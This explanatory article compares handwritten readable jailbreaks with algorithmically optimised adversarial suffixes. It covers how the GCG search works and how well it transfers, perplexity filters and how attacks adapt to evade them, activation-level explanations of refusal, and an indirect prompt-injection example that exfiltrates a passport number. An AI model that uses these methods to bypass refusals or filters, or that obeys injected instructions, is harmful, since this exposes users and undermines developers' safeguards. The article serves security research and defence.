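# Human-readable jailbreaks and gradient-optimised adversarial strings: whether they threaten deployed language models differently

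## The two kinds of attack and what is in dispute

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its safeguards are meant to block, such as working malware. The earliest jailbreaks were handwritten prompts in ordinary language. Since 2023 researchers have also generated them with algorithms that try changes to a text and keep those that bring the model closer to complying. The results often look like random characters. Security researchers disagree about whether the two kinds of attack endanger deployed systems differently. Part of the disagreement comes from the vocabulary, because "readable" describes the text and "optimised" describes how someone found it, so one prompt can be both.

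### Tokens, safety training and the deployed system

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary that usually has tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each entry a probability of coming next. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

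A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers add that tendency with further training that rewards helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's judgements of sample replies. This safety training makes refusals more probable but does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier, and a jailbreak is a text that makes compliance probable again. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on readable jailbreaks generated by algorithm, cites a two-part explanation from Wei and colleagues. First, training to follow instructions can conflict with training to refuse, and a prompt can exploit the conflict, for instance by ordering the model to play a character who never declines. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of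 text than the general training before it, so a model may be able to decode a request in cipher that resembles nothing it learned to refuse.

Commercial services add other defences around the model. The most important is the safety classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or replies and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its first "constitutional classifiers" cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% against an unguarded model to 4.4%, while adding 23.7% to computing costs. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model also include offline detection of misuse and stricter refusals for accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Developers can also update their defences when they learn of a new attack. In June 2026 Anthropic learned of a method for getting past the safeguards of its Claude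 Fable 5 model, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had trained a classifier against that method by the end of the month. The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests.

An attack that works on a bare model may therefore fail against the service built on it. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the model without its production safeguards, and noted that the tests measure only one layer of protection. The distinction also affects what people call a jailbreak. When a well-known jailbreaker posted screenshots of Fable 5 in June 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that coaxing a model past its conversational refusals was not the same as breaking its safety systems. The company said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated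 cyberattack. Most academic papers count any harmful request that the model answers as a jailbreak.

### Perplexity

Much of the case for treating readable prompts separately rests on one statistic. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, one takes the probability that the model gave each token in light of those before it, averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and takes the exponential of the average:

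perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁) ] )

Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to a text's tokens. If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, the fourth root of that is about 0.354, and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.8 equally likely tokens. Four tokens with a probability of 0.001 each give a perplexity of 1,000. Gibberish typically has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

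A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that the filter would reject prompts for strange wording, not for their subject. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the lowest threshold that lets every unaltered sample through.

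Because the formula takes an average, a long normal passage can hide a short strange one. Sixteen tokens with a probability of 0.5, followed by four with a probability of 0.001, have a combined perplexity of only 6.9. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a second filter that scores the text in short stretches and uses the worst score.

The score also depends on the model that computes it. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) used a very simple model that predicts each token from the one before it, based on counts of token pairs in a trillion tokens of text. Such a model gives almost all text a high perplexity, so they had to set the threshold at 38,276 to let 99.9% of ordinary text through. That figure can't be compared with perplexities computed by a modern chatbot.

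Low perplexity and readability are closely related, but a readable prompt can still be flagged by a perplexity filter. *LatentBreak* (2025), which presents an attack designed to produce short, fluent prompts, reports that these filters can also catch verbose prompts and long templates, which a person may read without difficulty.

### What a prompt looks like and how it was found

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues described the common view that algorithms produce unlimited gibberish, which filters can detect, while people write a small number of readable prompts, which companies can block one by one. Their own attack did not fit this view because it used an algorithm to write readable prompts. Readability and origin can combine in four ways.

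| | Made by a person | Found by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads as ordinary prose** | Role-play prompts such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which users share online | The prompts of Zhu and colleagues, built one token at a time to be both fluent and effective |
| **Looks odd or meaningless** | Requests in cipher, or with the sensitive words drawn in ASCII art | Suffixes like those that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 |

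The right-hand column covers several methods. The best known, Zou and colleagues' greedy coordinate gradient attack, uses the gradient, a calculation of how small changes to the input would change the model's output. Computing it requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. An attacker with only black-box access, who sees only the replies, can compute a string on an open model and hope that it transfers to the closed one. Other algorithms test random substitutions instead of using gradients. PAIR, another well-known method, has one language model rewrite a request repeatedly until a second model answers it. The resulting prompt is machine-written, but it is in ordinary language and producing it requires no access to weights.

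Researchers disagree about which property matters most when classifying attacks. Zhu and colleagues sort attacks by readability and length. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 116 attacks, divide them first by the attacker's access. They then sort black-box attacks by the part of the system they target and white-box attacks by optimisation method. Readability is not one of their main divisions.

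The lower left cell includes requests written in cipher. These look as strange as an optimised suffix, but a person can design the cipher without any search and explain it to someone else in a sentence. Evidence that strange-looking text is easy to filter therefore doesn't show that a filter stops only experts.

Some attacks also move from one cell to another. In *Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts*, Das, Raff and colleagues (2024) took meaningless suffixes produced by random search, converted them into plain English sentences, and put these in prompts with summaries of well-known films. A reader would think a person had written the resulting prompts, although their key sentences were derived from an optimiser's output.

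### The two positions

Das and colleagues argue most directly that readable prompts are a distinct threat. They say reviewers can easily spot a nonsensical string, so a sophisticated adversary would switch to innocent-looking prompts, which are "much harder to detect or audit". They expect the problem to grow as attackers turn to natural language, citing work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which Google's Gemini 1.5 models resisted nonsensical inputs better than earlier systems but remained vulnerable to natural-language attacks. *GASP* (2024) addresses the same concern about detection in its black-box method for generating suffixes. The method searches for suffixes that maximise harmful output under the constraint that the text stay natural, because moderators or automated detectors may flag anything else.

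The other half of the case is that people without technical training can use readable prompts. Das and colleagues partly support this, since their method needs no model weights and they call its techniques "surprisingly simple". But they also concede that readable attacks take a lot of human labour to craft, and they refer in their abstract to "skilled attackers". Zhu and colleagues give a better argument when they observe that effective handwritten prompts often end up on public websites, where anyone can copy them, although this publicity also lets companies block them.

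Several researchers dispute this, not all of them in response to Das and colleagues. More than a year earlier, Jain and colleagues doubted that attackers gain much by making a prompt look innocent. Image-recognition researchers traditionally study alterations too small for a person to notice. Jain and colleagues thought this a poor model for chatbots, because "LLM inputs are not checked by humans", and proposed to judge attackers by their computing budget instead. Their premise is now somewhat dated, because developers also look for misuse after the event, and a sender whose prompt gets an answer may still lose their account.

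Boreiko and colleagues agree that fluency is a key difference between attacks, but they challenge the idea that fluent attacks are the greater threat. When they adapted optimised attacks to stay under a perplexity limit, the best of these still succeeded more often than attacks designed from the start to read naturally. They tested ten open models of at most 13 billion parameters, with a protective system prompt and no safety classifier, so the ranking may not hold for a commercial service.

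Anthropic's argument concerns what an attacker gains. In the Fable 5 case, the company tested weaker models on the same tasks and found that they could identify the same software flaws. It concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to its newest model. The argument would apply equally to a gibberish string. If it is extended to readable jailbreaks in general, it implies that they mainly lower the skill needed to misuse a model and add nothing that a determined person could not get elsewhere. Someone could accept that and still think that lowering the skill needed is dangerous.

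### Three claims to test

"A different threat" can mean that readable jailbreaks are harder to detect, that more people can use them, or that they produce more harmful output. Each claim could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

How easily an attack is detected depends on the detector, so claims about detection should name it. Perplexity filters respond to unusual sequences of tokens, whereas safety classifiers respond largely to content. A classifier may recognise a plainly worded request more easily than an encoded one, in which case readability could help the defender. A fair comparison would test several kinds of attack against the same detector at the same false-alarm rate, and would report handwritten and optimised readable prompts separately. If both escape detection equally often, the advantage comes from the wording rather than from how the prompt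 was produced.

Estimating how many people can use an attack requires separating the effort of finding it from the effort of repeating it. A gradient search takes model weights, hardware and expertise, but anyone can paste the resulting string. A good role-play prompt may take days of ingenuity to invent, but copying it is also easy. Anthropic separates the two kinds of effort in a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it published after Fable 5 returned to service. "Discoverability" is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and "ease of weaponization" is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. The other two axes measure what the attacker gains, through how far the jailbreak goes beyond existing tools and how many distinct tasks it works for (its breadth). A jailbreak with the top score for breadth is close to a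 universal one, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests.

Harm is the hardest of the three to measure. Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a compliant answer. A judge, usually another language model, decides what counts as compliant. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a judge able to recognise every jailbreak would already solve the problem, since developers could use it as a filter. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that most earlier automated scoring methods gave high marks to compliant but useless replies, and that requests in unusual encodings often seemed to make a model less capable. Later work measures this loss of accuracy, which *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named the "jailbreak tax", and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that more capable models lose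 less. A readable prompt and a gibberish one that jailbreak the same model are both limited by what that model can do, so any difference in harm per answer has to come from the tax or from the range of requests that each prompt gets the model to answer.

Even an accurate answer adds little if the attacker could have found it elsewhere. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would rate as serious on Anthropic's scale. The same output today would rate zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring and makes the finding "informational", however many people could use the technique. The scale therefore assumes that one side of the dispute is right, and Anthropic had just defended its own model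 on the same grounds.

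## The 2023 suffix attack and its successors

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced the attack that most later work on optimised strings builds on. The attack leaves the user's harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix of about 20 tokens, chosen by an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Similar versions of the algorithm's components already existed, but earlier automatic searches had not worked reliably against safety-trained chatbots.

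### How the search works

An optimiser needs a number to improve. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model opens its reply by agreeing, with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. If x is the whole prompt, suffix included, and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of that opening, the algorithm looks for the suffix that minimises

loss(x) = −[ log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_H₋₁) ]

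These are the same log-probabilities used to compute perplexity, but they are calculated for the reply rather than the prompt. The formula doesn't reward a suffix for making sense, so the search usually produces gibberish.

Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of the response because a model that begins by agreeing tends to continue. Targeting a complete harmful answer would tie the suffix to one request and to one of many possible answers. The opening also needs to restate the request, because a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would make "sure" a likely first word too.

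Finding the suffix is hard because text is discrete. Someone attacking an image classifier can use the gradient to adjust every pixel slightly, but a token can only be swapped for another token. The Llama-based models of 2023 had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even if the attacker changes only one token at a time, there are 640,000 options at every step.

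GCG uses the gradient to shorten that list. A model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and the gradient shows how the loss would respond if the vector at a given position moved a little. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, set out the approximation behind the shortlist:

change in loss ≈ gradient · (embedding of new token − embedding of current token)

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every entry in the vocabulary at every position. The estimate is rough because it is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses it only to pick the 256 most promising replacements for each position, or 5,120 for a 20-token suffix. It draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats the process from there. A run of 500 steps tests 256,000 suffixes.

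Small details of the search greatly affected its success rate. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, was almost identical to GCG, but at each step it chose one position in advance and tried replacements only there. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat output particular harmful sentences word for word, AutoPrompt succeeded 3% of the time and GCG 57%.

To make one suffix work for many requests, the algorithm adds up the losses and gradients for all of them. It starts with one request and adds the next once the suffix works on all the current ones. The sum can also include losses from several models if they share a vocabulary. Using several models is meant to produce a suffix that exploits something they have in common, and so works on other models too.

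### Transfer in 2023 and since

With white-box access, the researchers fitted a single suffix to 25 requests, and it got Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, to comply with 98 of 100 new ones. The equivalent suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84. The result that attracted the most attention was that the attack transferred to commercial systems whose weights the researchers had never seen. The table shows the percentage of 388 new requests that each system complied with.

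| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus a plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus one suffix computed on four Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Request with several suffixes tried in turn | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

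The bottom row counts a request as a success if any of the suffixes worked, so it overstates the success rate an attacker could expect from a single suffix. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of an optimisation run and then declined as the suffix overfitted to the models it was optimised on.

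Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim of general transfer on 13 open models. They used the same combinations of source models, computed three suffixes for each, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies. The average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes did not transfer in either direction between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models. Even suffixes computed directly on the 13-billion-parameter model raised the success rate by only 4 points on average.

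Meade and colleagues traced the difference to safety training. The resistant models had all been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback or a related preference-based method. Models trained only to imitate good answers were much easier to attack, although several refused plain harmful requests almost as often. Vicuna, the source of many of the 2023 suffixes, belongs to this weaker group. The team reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they noted that OpenAI might have patched either model. They concluded that GCG does not reliably find transferable strings, which leaves open whether such strings exist.

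Part of the early success also came from how people scored the replies. Meade and colleagues judged replies with a classifier because they considered the earlier method, which looks for set phrases, brittle. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), 250 steps of GCG on each of 22 requests gave a 100% success rate on the small model Qwen3-1.7B by phrase matching, but 50% according to a judge of harmful content. On Gemma-2-2B the figures were 36.4% and 13.6%.

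The gap comes from the objective, since a model can agree in its first sentence and then refuse or say nothing useful. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, saw this often with Llama-3.1-8B, on which GCG reached 30%. Much of the work since 2023 has tried to fix this. Xu and colleagues penalise refusals that follow the agreeing opening, and report 100% on Llama-2-7B-Chat against 54% for GCG, as well as suffixes that transfer better. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) reviews other successors, which change the starting string, the position of the inserted tokens or the target phrase. Wu and colleagues drop both the gradient and the agreeing opening. Their program swaps and reorders words in the request and keeps the versions that draw the most harmful replies. On Llama-3.1-8B it succeeded on 66% of requests when they counted only its top-ranked prompt. The strongest optimiser in this comparison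 therefore produced prompts made mostly of ordinary words rather than gibberish.

Most of these tests use open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Llama-2 dates from 2023. Evidence about current commercial systems is thinner. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, says that gibberish attacks still work, but that strings computed on open models transfer less well than they did because companies train their models in increasingly different ways. The think tank CNAS (2026) likewise says closed models had been hard to jailbreak for attackers who could not see their parameters. Both consider boundary point jailbreaking, a black-box search that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026, the more serious development.

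CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast interview from September 2026, is weak evidence against this. The description of the interview, with Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the security company Gray Swan AI, mentions jailbreaks that were found on small open models and transferred straight to frontier systems. But Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 paper, and the description gives no date, model or success rate, so it may well refer to the original results rather than to attacks on the leading models of 2026.

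### Finding a string and reusing one

To compute a new suffix with GCG, an attacker needs:

- the weights of the target, or of an open model similar enough for the result to transfer
- a graphics processor with enough memory to hold the model and compute gradients through it
- code, which Zou and colleagues released along with their paper
- time for repeated attempts, since a run can fail. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours per suffix, and two of their three suffixes for Llama-2-13B-Chat still drew no harmful replies to the requests they were fitted to.

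Meade and colleagues thought that this was more computing power than an average attacker has, but they did not study attackers, and cloud companies rent out suitable hardware by the hour. The attack has also become more efficient. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, wrote that GCG needs roughly 1,000 iterations per suffix and reported that a different loss function cut the number of queries by 80%.

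An attacker who has a model's weights and only wants answers from that model has little reason to compute a suffix. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* how to switch off refusal by editing the weights directly, for less than $5 of computing on a 70-billion-parameter model. Computing a suffix is worthwhile when the attacker can only send text to a system that somebody else runs. If that system uses an open-weight model, the attacker can compute the suffix on the same weights and does not have to rely on transfer from another model.

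Pasting a string that someone else has found takes none of this, but most strings don't generalise well across requests. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) computed 1,200 suffixes on the small model Gemma-2-2B, each for a single request, and tested each on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on between 20% and 60%.

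Fitting a suffix to many requests helps, but a shared suffix can still be much weaker than one tailored to a single request. In a comparison by Arditi and colleagues, tailored suffixes succeeded 34.5% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, compared with 20.0% for one suffix used on every request. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 36.0% and 5.5%. The difference was small on Qwen-7B, at 79.5% and 73.3%.

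Even specialists reuse strings. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GCG was ineffective on both models it studied, and uses suffixes from an existing collection instead. AmpleGCG, one of the successors that Xu and colleagues tested, is a model trained on successful suffixes that can quickly write hundreds of new ones. It was less effective than running the search, with success rates of 66% on Vicuna and 28% on Llama-2, but its users don't have to compute a gradient.

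So people without expertise can use optimised strings, and because the code is public, finding one takes technical competence and patience more than original research. Expertise matters more once a string stops working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, observe that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and a published string is easy to recognise even without a filter for gibberish. Someone who merely pasted the string cannot repair it and must wait for a new one, whereas someone whose role-play prompt has stopped working can at least try different words.

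In a small test reported in the 2023 paper, one of its authors took the requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each, leaving the gibberish suffix unchanged. Nearly all of them then worked. The author was not a typical user, but the edits were simple changes of phrasing. Gleave describes a similar combination of social engineering and optimisation as potent today, with social engineering contributing most of the effect and optimisation making it reliable.

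### Whether both kinds suppress refusal in the same way

If gibberish and readable prompts disabled refusal through the same internal mechanism, one fix might stop both. Researchers have looked for such a mechanism in the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in a range of open chat models depends on a single direction in the space of these activations. When they removed the component along that direction, the models stopped refusing.

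They then examined one suffix on one small model, Qwen-1.8B-Chat, using 128 harmful requests. The refusal direction was strongly active at the end of the prompt both without a suffix and with a random suffix of the same length. The optimised suffix reduced its activation to about the level seen with a harmless request. Attention heads draw information from earlier tokens, and with the optimised suffix, the heads that contribute most to refusal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

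*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) provides the best evidence that readable jailbreaks affect models in a similar way to GCG suffixes. The paper compared activations for the same requests with and without a jailbreak, and averaged the differences into one vector for each type of jailbreak. It then subtracted these vectors from the models' activations as they processed prompts that had previously succeeded. On two Vicuna models and Qwen1.5-14B, the vector from GCG suffixes stopped every attack in the test sets, including role-play prompts and requests for a poem. The vectors from readable jailbreaks also stopped GCG suffixes. A random vector of the same size left 57% to 66% of the attacks working, so simple disruption explains only part of the effect.

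This shows that the attacks share some effect on the model and that reversing it restores refusal, but they could produce that effect in different ways. Ben-Tov and colleagues found such a difference when they measured how much each part of a prompt contributes to the last position before the reply begins. GCG suffixes dominated that position, contributing more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, while the request's own influence almost disappeared. A handwritten instruction to cooperate and begin by agreeing did not dominate it, although such an instruction can also work as a jailbreak. The suffixes that worked on the most requests dominated most strongly.

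Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, argue against a common mechanism more generally. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict from a model's activations whether an attack would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on attack types included in their training data. On other types, accuracy averaged under 70% for most models and was often worse than guessing. This does not directly contradict Ball and colleagues, because a signal that predicts success need not be the one that restores refusal when researchers change it.

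These differences do not correspond to readability, however, because human-readable jailbreaks also differ from one another in how they affect a model. *HARC* (2026) separates a model's internal signal that a request is harmful from its signal to refuse. While the model reads the prompt, DAN suppresses the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR's machine-written prompts do nearly the opposite, making the request register as harmless while the refusal signal stays active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppresses both. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) tested parts of prompts separately, including personas, scenarios and closing instructions, and found that the effect of each depends on the context around it.

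Some gibberish seems to affect a model much as a meaningful prompt would. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that the internal representations of nonsense triggers lay close to those of the harmful text they were meant to elicit, and suggested that the model might be processing the triggers as meaningful. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that one of the largest changes GCG suffixes caused in Qwen3-8B was a shift from refusing on policy grounds towards complying in the role of a persona. This is what users ask for in plain words with a role-play prompt, though the search that produced the suffixes had no instruction to imitate role-play.

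For defenders, how an attack works matters more than how its text looks. Ben-Tov and colleagues at least halved the success of GCG suffixes by damping their unusual influence on the final tokens, with little loss in the model's general usefulness. The handwritten jailbreak in their comparison lacked this unusual influence, so the same defence would probably be less effective against it. Kirch and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor trained on role-play prompts could also miss other readable attacks.

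## Filtering prompts by perplexity

Within months of the suffix attack, two teams reported that perplexity filters could catch nearly all the strings it produced. One of them found that its filter missed every handwritten jailbreak in the test. These results are the main evidence that readable jailbreaks are harder to detect than optimised strings. Their relevance to a commercial service depends on whether attackers can adapt to such a filter and whether anyone relies on one.

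### Setting the threshold

A whole-prompt filter averages perplexity over the entire message, while a windowed filter blocks the message if any short stretch exceeds the threshold. If the window is much longer than the adversarial suffix, the normal text around the suffix lowers the average. If the window is very short, a rare name or typing error is enough to trigger the filter. Jain and colleagues found that windows of 10 tokens worked best on average against suffixes of different lengths.

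Some researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity score among plainly worded harmful requests. This lets all of those requests through but does not limit how much ordinary text the filter blocks. Others choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as the 0.5% mentioned in *LatentBreak*, and set the threshold at the score that only this share of ordinary prompts exceeds.

A third approach uses known attacks to set the threshold. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for part of a toolkit that companies can add to their chatbots, gives a default threshold of 1,845.65 for the start and end of a prompt. This was the second-lowest perplexity among 50 prompts made with GCG, the gradient search behind the 2023 suffixes. NVIDIA reports that the filter detects 49 of the 50, but this result follows from the choice of threshold and is weak evidence of how well the filter would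 detect new attacks. The false-alarm rate of 0.04% on a collection of harmless prompts is more informative.

### What the filters caught and missed

Jain and colleagues computed 20-token GCG suffixes on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, and tried them on these and three other chat models of similar size. They used each model to measure the perplexity of its own input. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. The windowed filter blocked every attack on all five models. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of attacks on one model and none on the other four.

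The filters also blocked many harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, the whole-prompt filter rejected 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered this too high for a service that refuses whatever the filter flags. They suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

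Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, examined these false alarms more closely by using GPT-2, a small older model, to score about 1,400 GCG prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many were single words or short phrases. Others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

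Length helps separate ordinary prompts from suffix attacks. In a prompt of three or four tokens, one rare word can make the perplexity high. A suffix attack cannot be that short, because it contains a complete request as well as the suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. On held-out prompts, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks. It missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of regular text. They thought the method might also catch requests in cipher, but did not test this.

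Twenty-three prompts from one collection is a small sample, but later tests gave similar results. *JailbreakBench* (2024) ran several attacks and defences on the same 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that Vicuna-13B answered. Erase-and-Check, a content-based defence, deletes tokens from the end of the prompt and has a safety classifier, Llama Guard, check the shortened versions.

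| Attack | Text | No defence | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Plain request with a gibberish suffix | 80 | 3 | 17 |
| PAIR | Readable, written by a language model | 69 | 69 | 0 |
| Popular role-play template | Readable, written by a person | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| Template plus random search | Handwritten template with a searched suffix | 89 | 88 | 24 |

The perplexity filter made no difference to either readable attack, although a machine wrote one and a person wrote the other. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, reports a similar contrast on Vicuna, where PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 81% and GCG's from 56% to 3%. The wording of a prompt therefore explains the gap better than whether a person or a machine wrote it. The results on GPT-3.5 fit this pattern less well. In *JailbreakBench*, PAIR's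 success rate on that model fell from 71% to 17% with the filter on, possibly in part because the model answered differently when the researchers sent the prompts again.

A prompt that gets past the filter may still fail to jailbreak the model. The role-play template that worked for 90 requests on Vicuna worked for none on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, even with no added defence. *JailbreakBench* suggests that OpenAI had patched its models against the template because it was so popular.

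Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, repeated the test with newer models. They gathered 100 readable jailbreaks, mostly from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. A windowed perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, which included 346 successful jailbreaks. Those records cover only 100 prompts, each counted for six models and five thresholds, so the effective sample is smaller than 3,000. The jailbreaks scored at or below the normal perplexity range, so a stricter threshold would block harmless prompts before it blocked these.

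Many readable jailbreaks are unusually long, which can still give them a statistical signature. A second check in NVIDIA's toolkit divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, which indicate long, predictable text. At the default setting, it detected 31% of a mixed set of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of harmless prompts. NVIDIA found that many of these false alarms resembled system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write for their chatbots.

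### Attackers who plan for the filter

The GCG suffixes in these tests came from a search that took no account of perplexity. Jain and colleagues also tried adding it to the number that the search minimises:

combined loss = (1 − α) × loss for the agreeing reply + α × loss for perplexity

The weight α sets how strongly the attack favours natural-looking text, and α = 0 gives the original attack. The search could not satisfy both aims of jailbreaking the model and producing natural-looking text. As α rose, the success rate soon fell below that of the same harmful requests with no suffix. At α = 0.1, the highest value before the attack became useless, almost all prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

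A shorter suffix did better, since it has fewer odd tokens to hide. With α at 0.1 and a 10-token window, the results were:

| Suffix length | Attack success without the filter | Prompts that passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

If passing the filter and jailbreaking the model were independent, about 17% of the 10-token prompts would do both. That is well below the 79% to 96% that the unconstrained attack achieved on its source models, but an attacker who can make many attempts needs only one success. Jain and colleagues said that their conclusion depended on the weakness of the optimisers then available and might not last.

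Boreiko and colleagues later got much better results with random search. Their program drew candidates from the 100,000 most common token pairs and accepted a new token only if it improved the attack and kept the prompt under the perplexity limit. Against Llama-2-7B, the attack's success rate fell from 90% with no filter to 62% with a perplexity filter. The rate was the same whether the filter checked the whole prompt or windows of it, when the model scored its own input. Finding prompts that passed the filter took about seven times as much computation as the unfiltered attack.

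The two studies disagree partly because they used different thresholds. Boreiko and colleagues' filter blocked 0.1% of ordinary prompts, while Jain and colleagues' filters blocked 6% to 9%. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their filter to block 5% of ordinary text, the attack's success rate rarely exceeded 25% on Llama-2-7B. A perplexity filter can therefore stop many adapted attacks, but only by blocking more ordinary prompts than most services would accept.

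The handwritten template around the request may also help the attacker, because its readable text lowers the average perplexity of the whole prompt. In *JailbreakBench*, the filter barely affected an attack on Vicuna that combined a template with a searched suffix. It reduced the same attack's success from 90% to 73% on Llama-2, from 93% to 61% on GPT-3.5 and from 78% to 70% on GPT-4. Boreiko and colleagues found that a filter with an 8-token window blocked nearly all prompts from this attack until they adapted the attack. The template does not lower the perplexity of a short window around the suffix. Other algorithms search for prompts that read naturally from start to finish.

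### Google's tests on Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested perplexity filters on a commercial model, but against a different kind of attack. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will retrieve, such as an email. The user asks the model to summarise the email, which contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The person typing the prompt is the victim, and the filter examines only the retrieved email.

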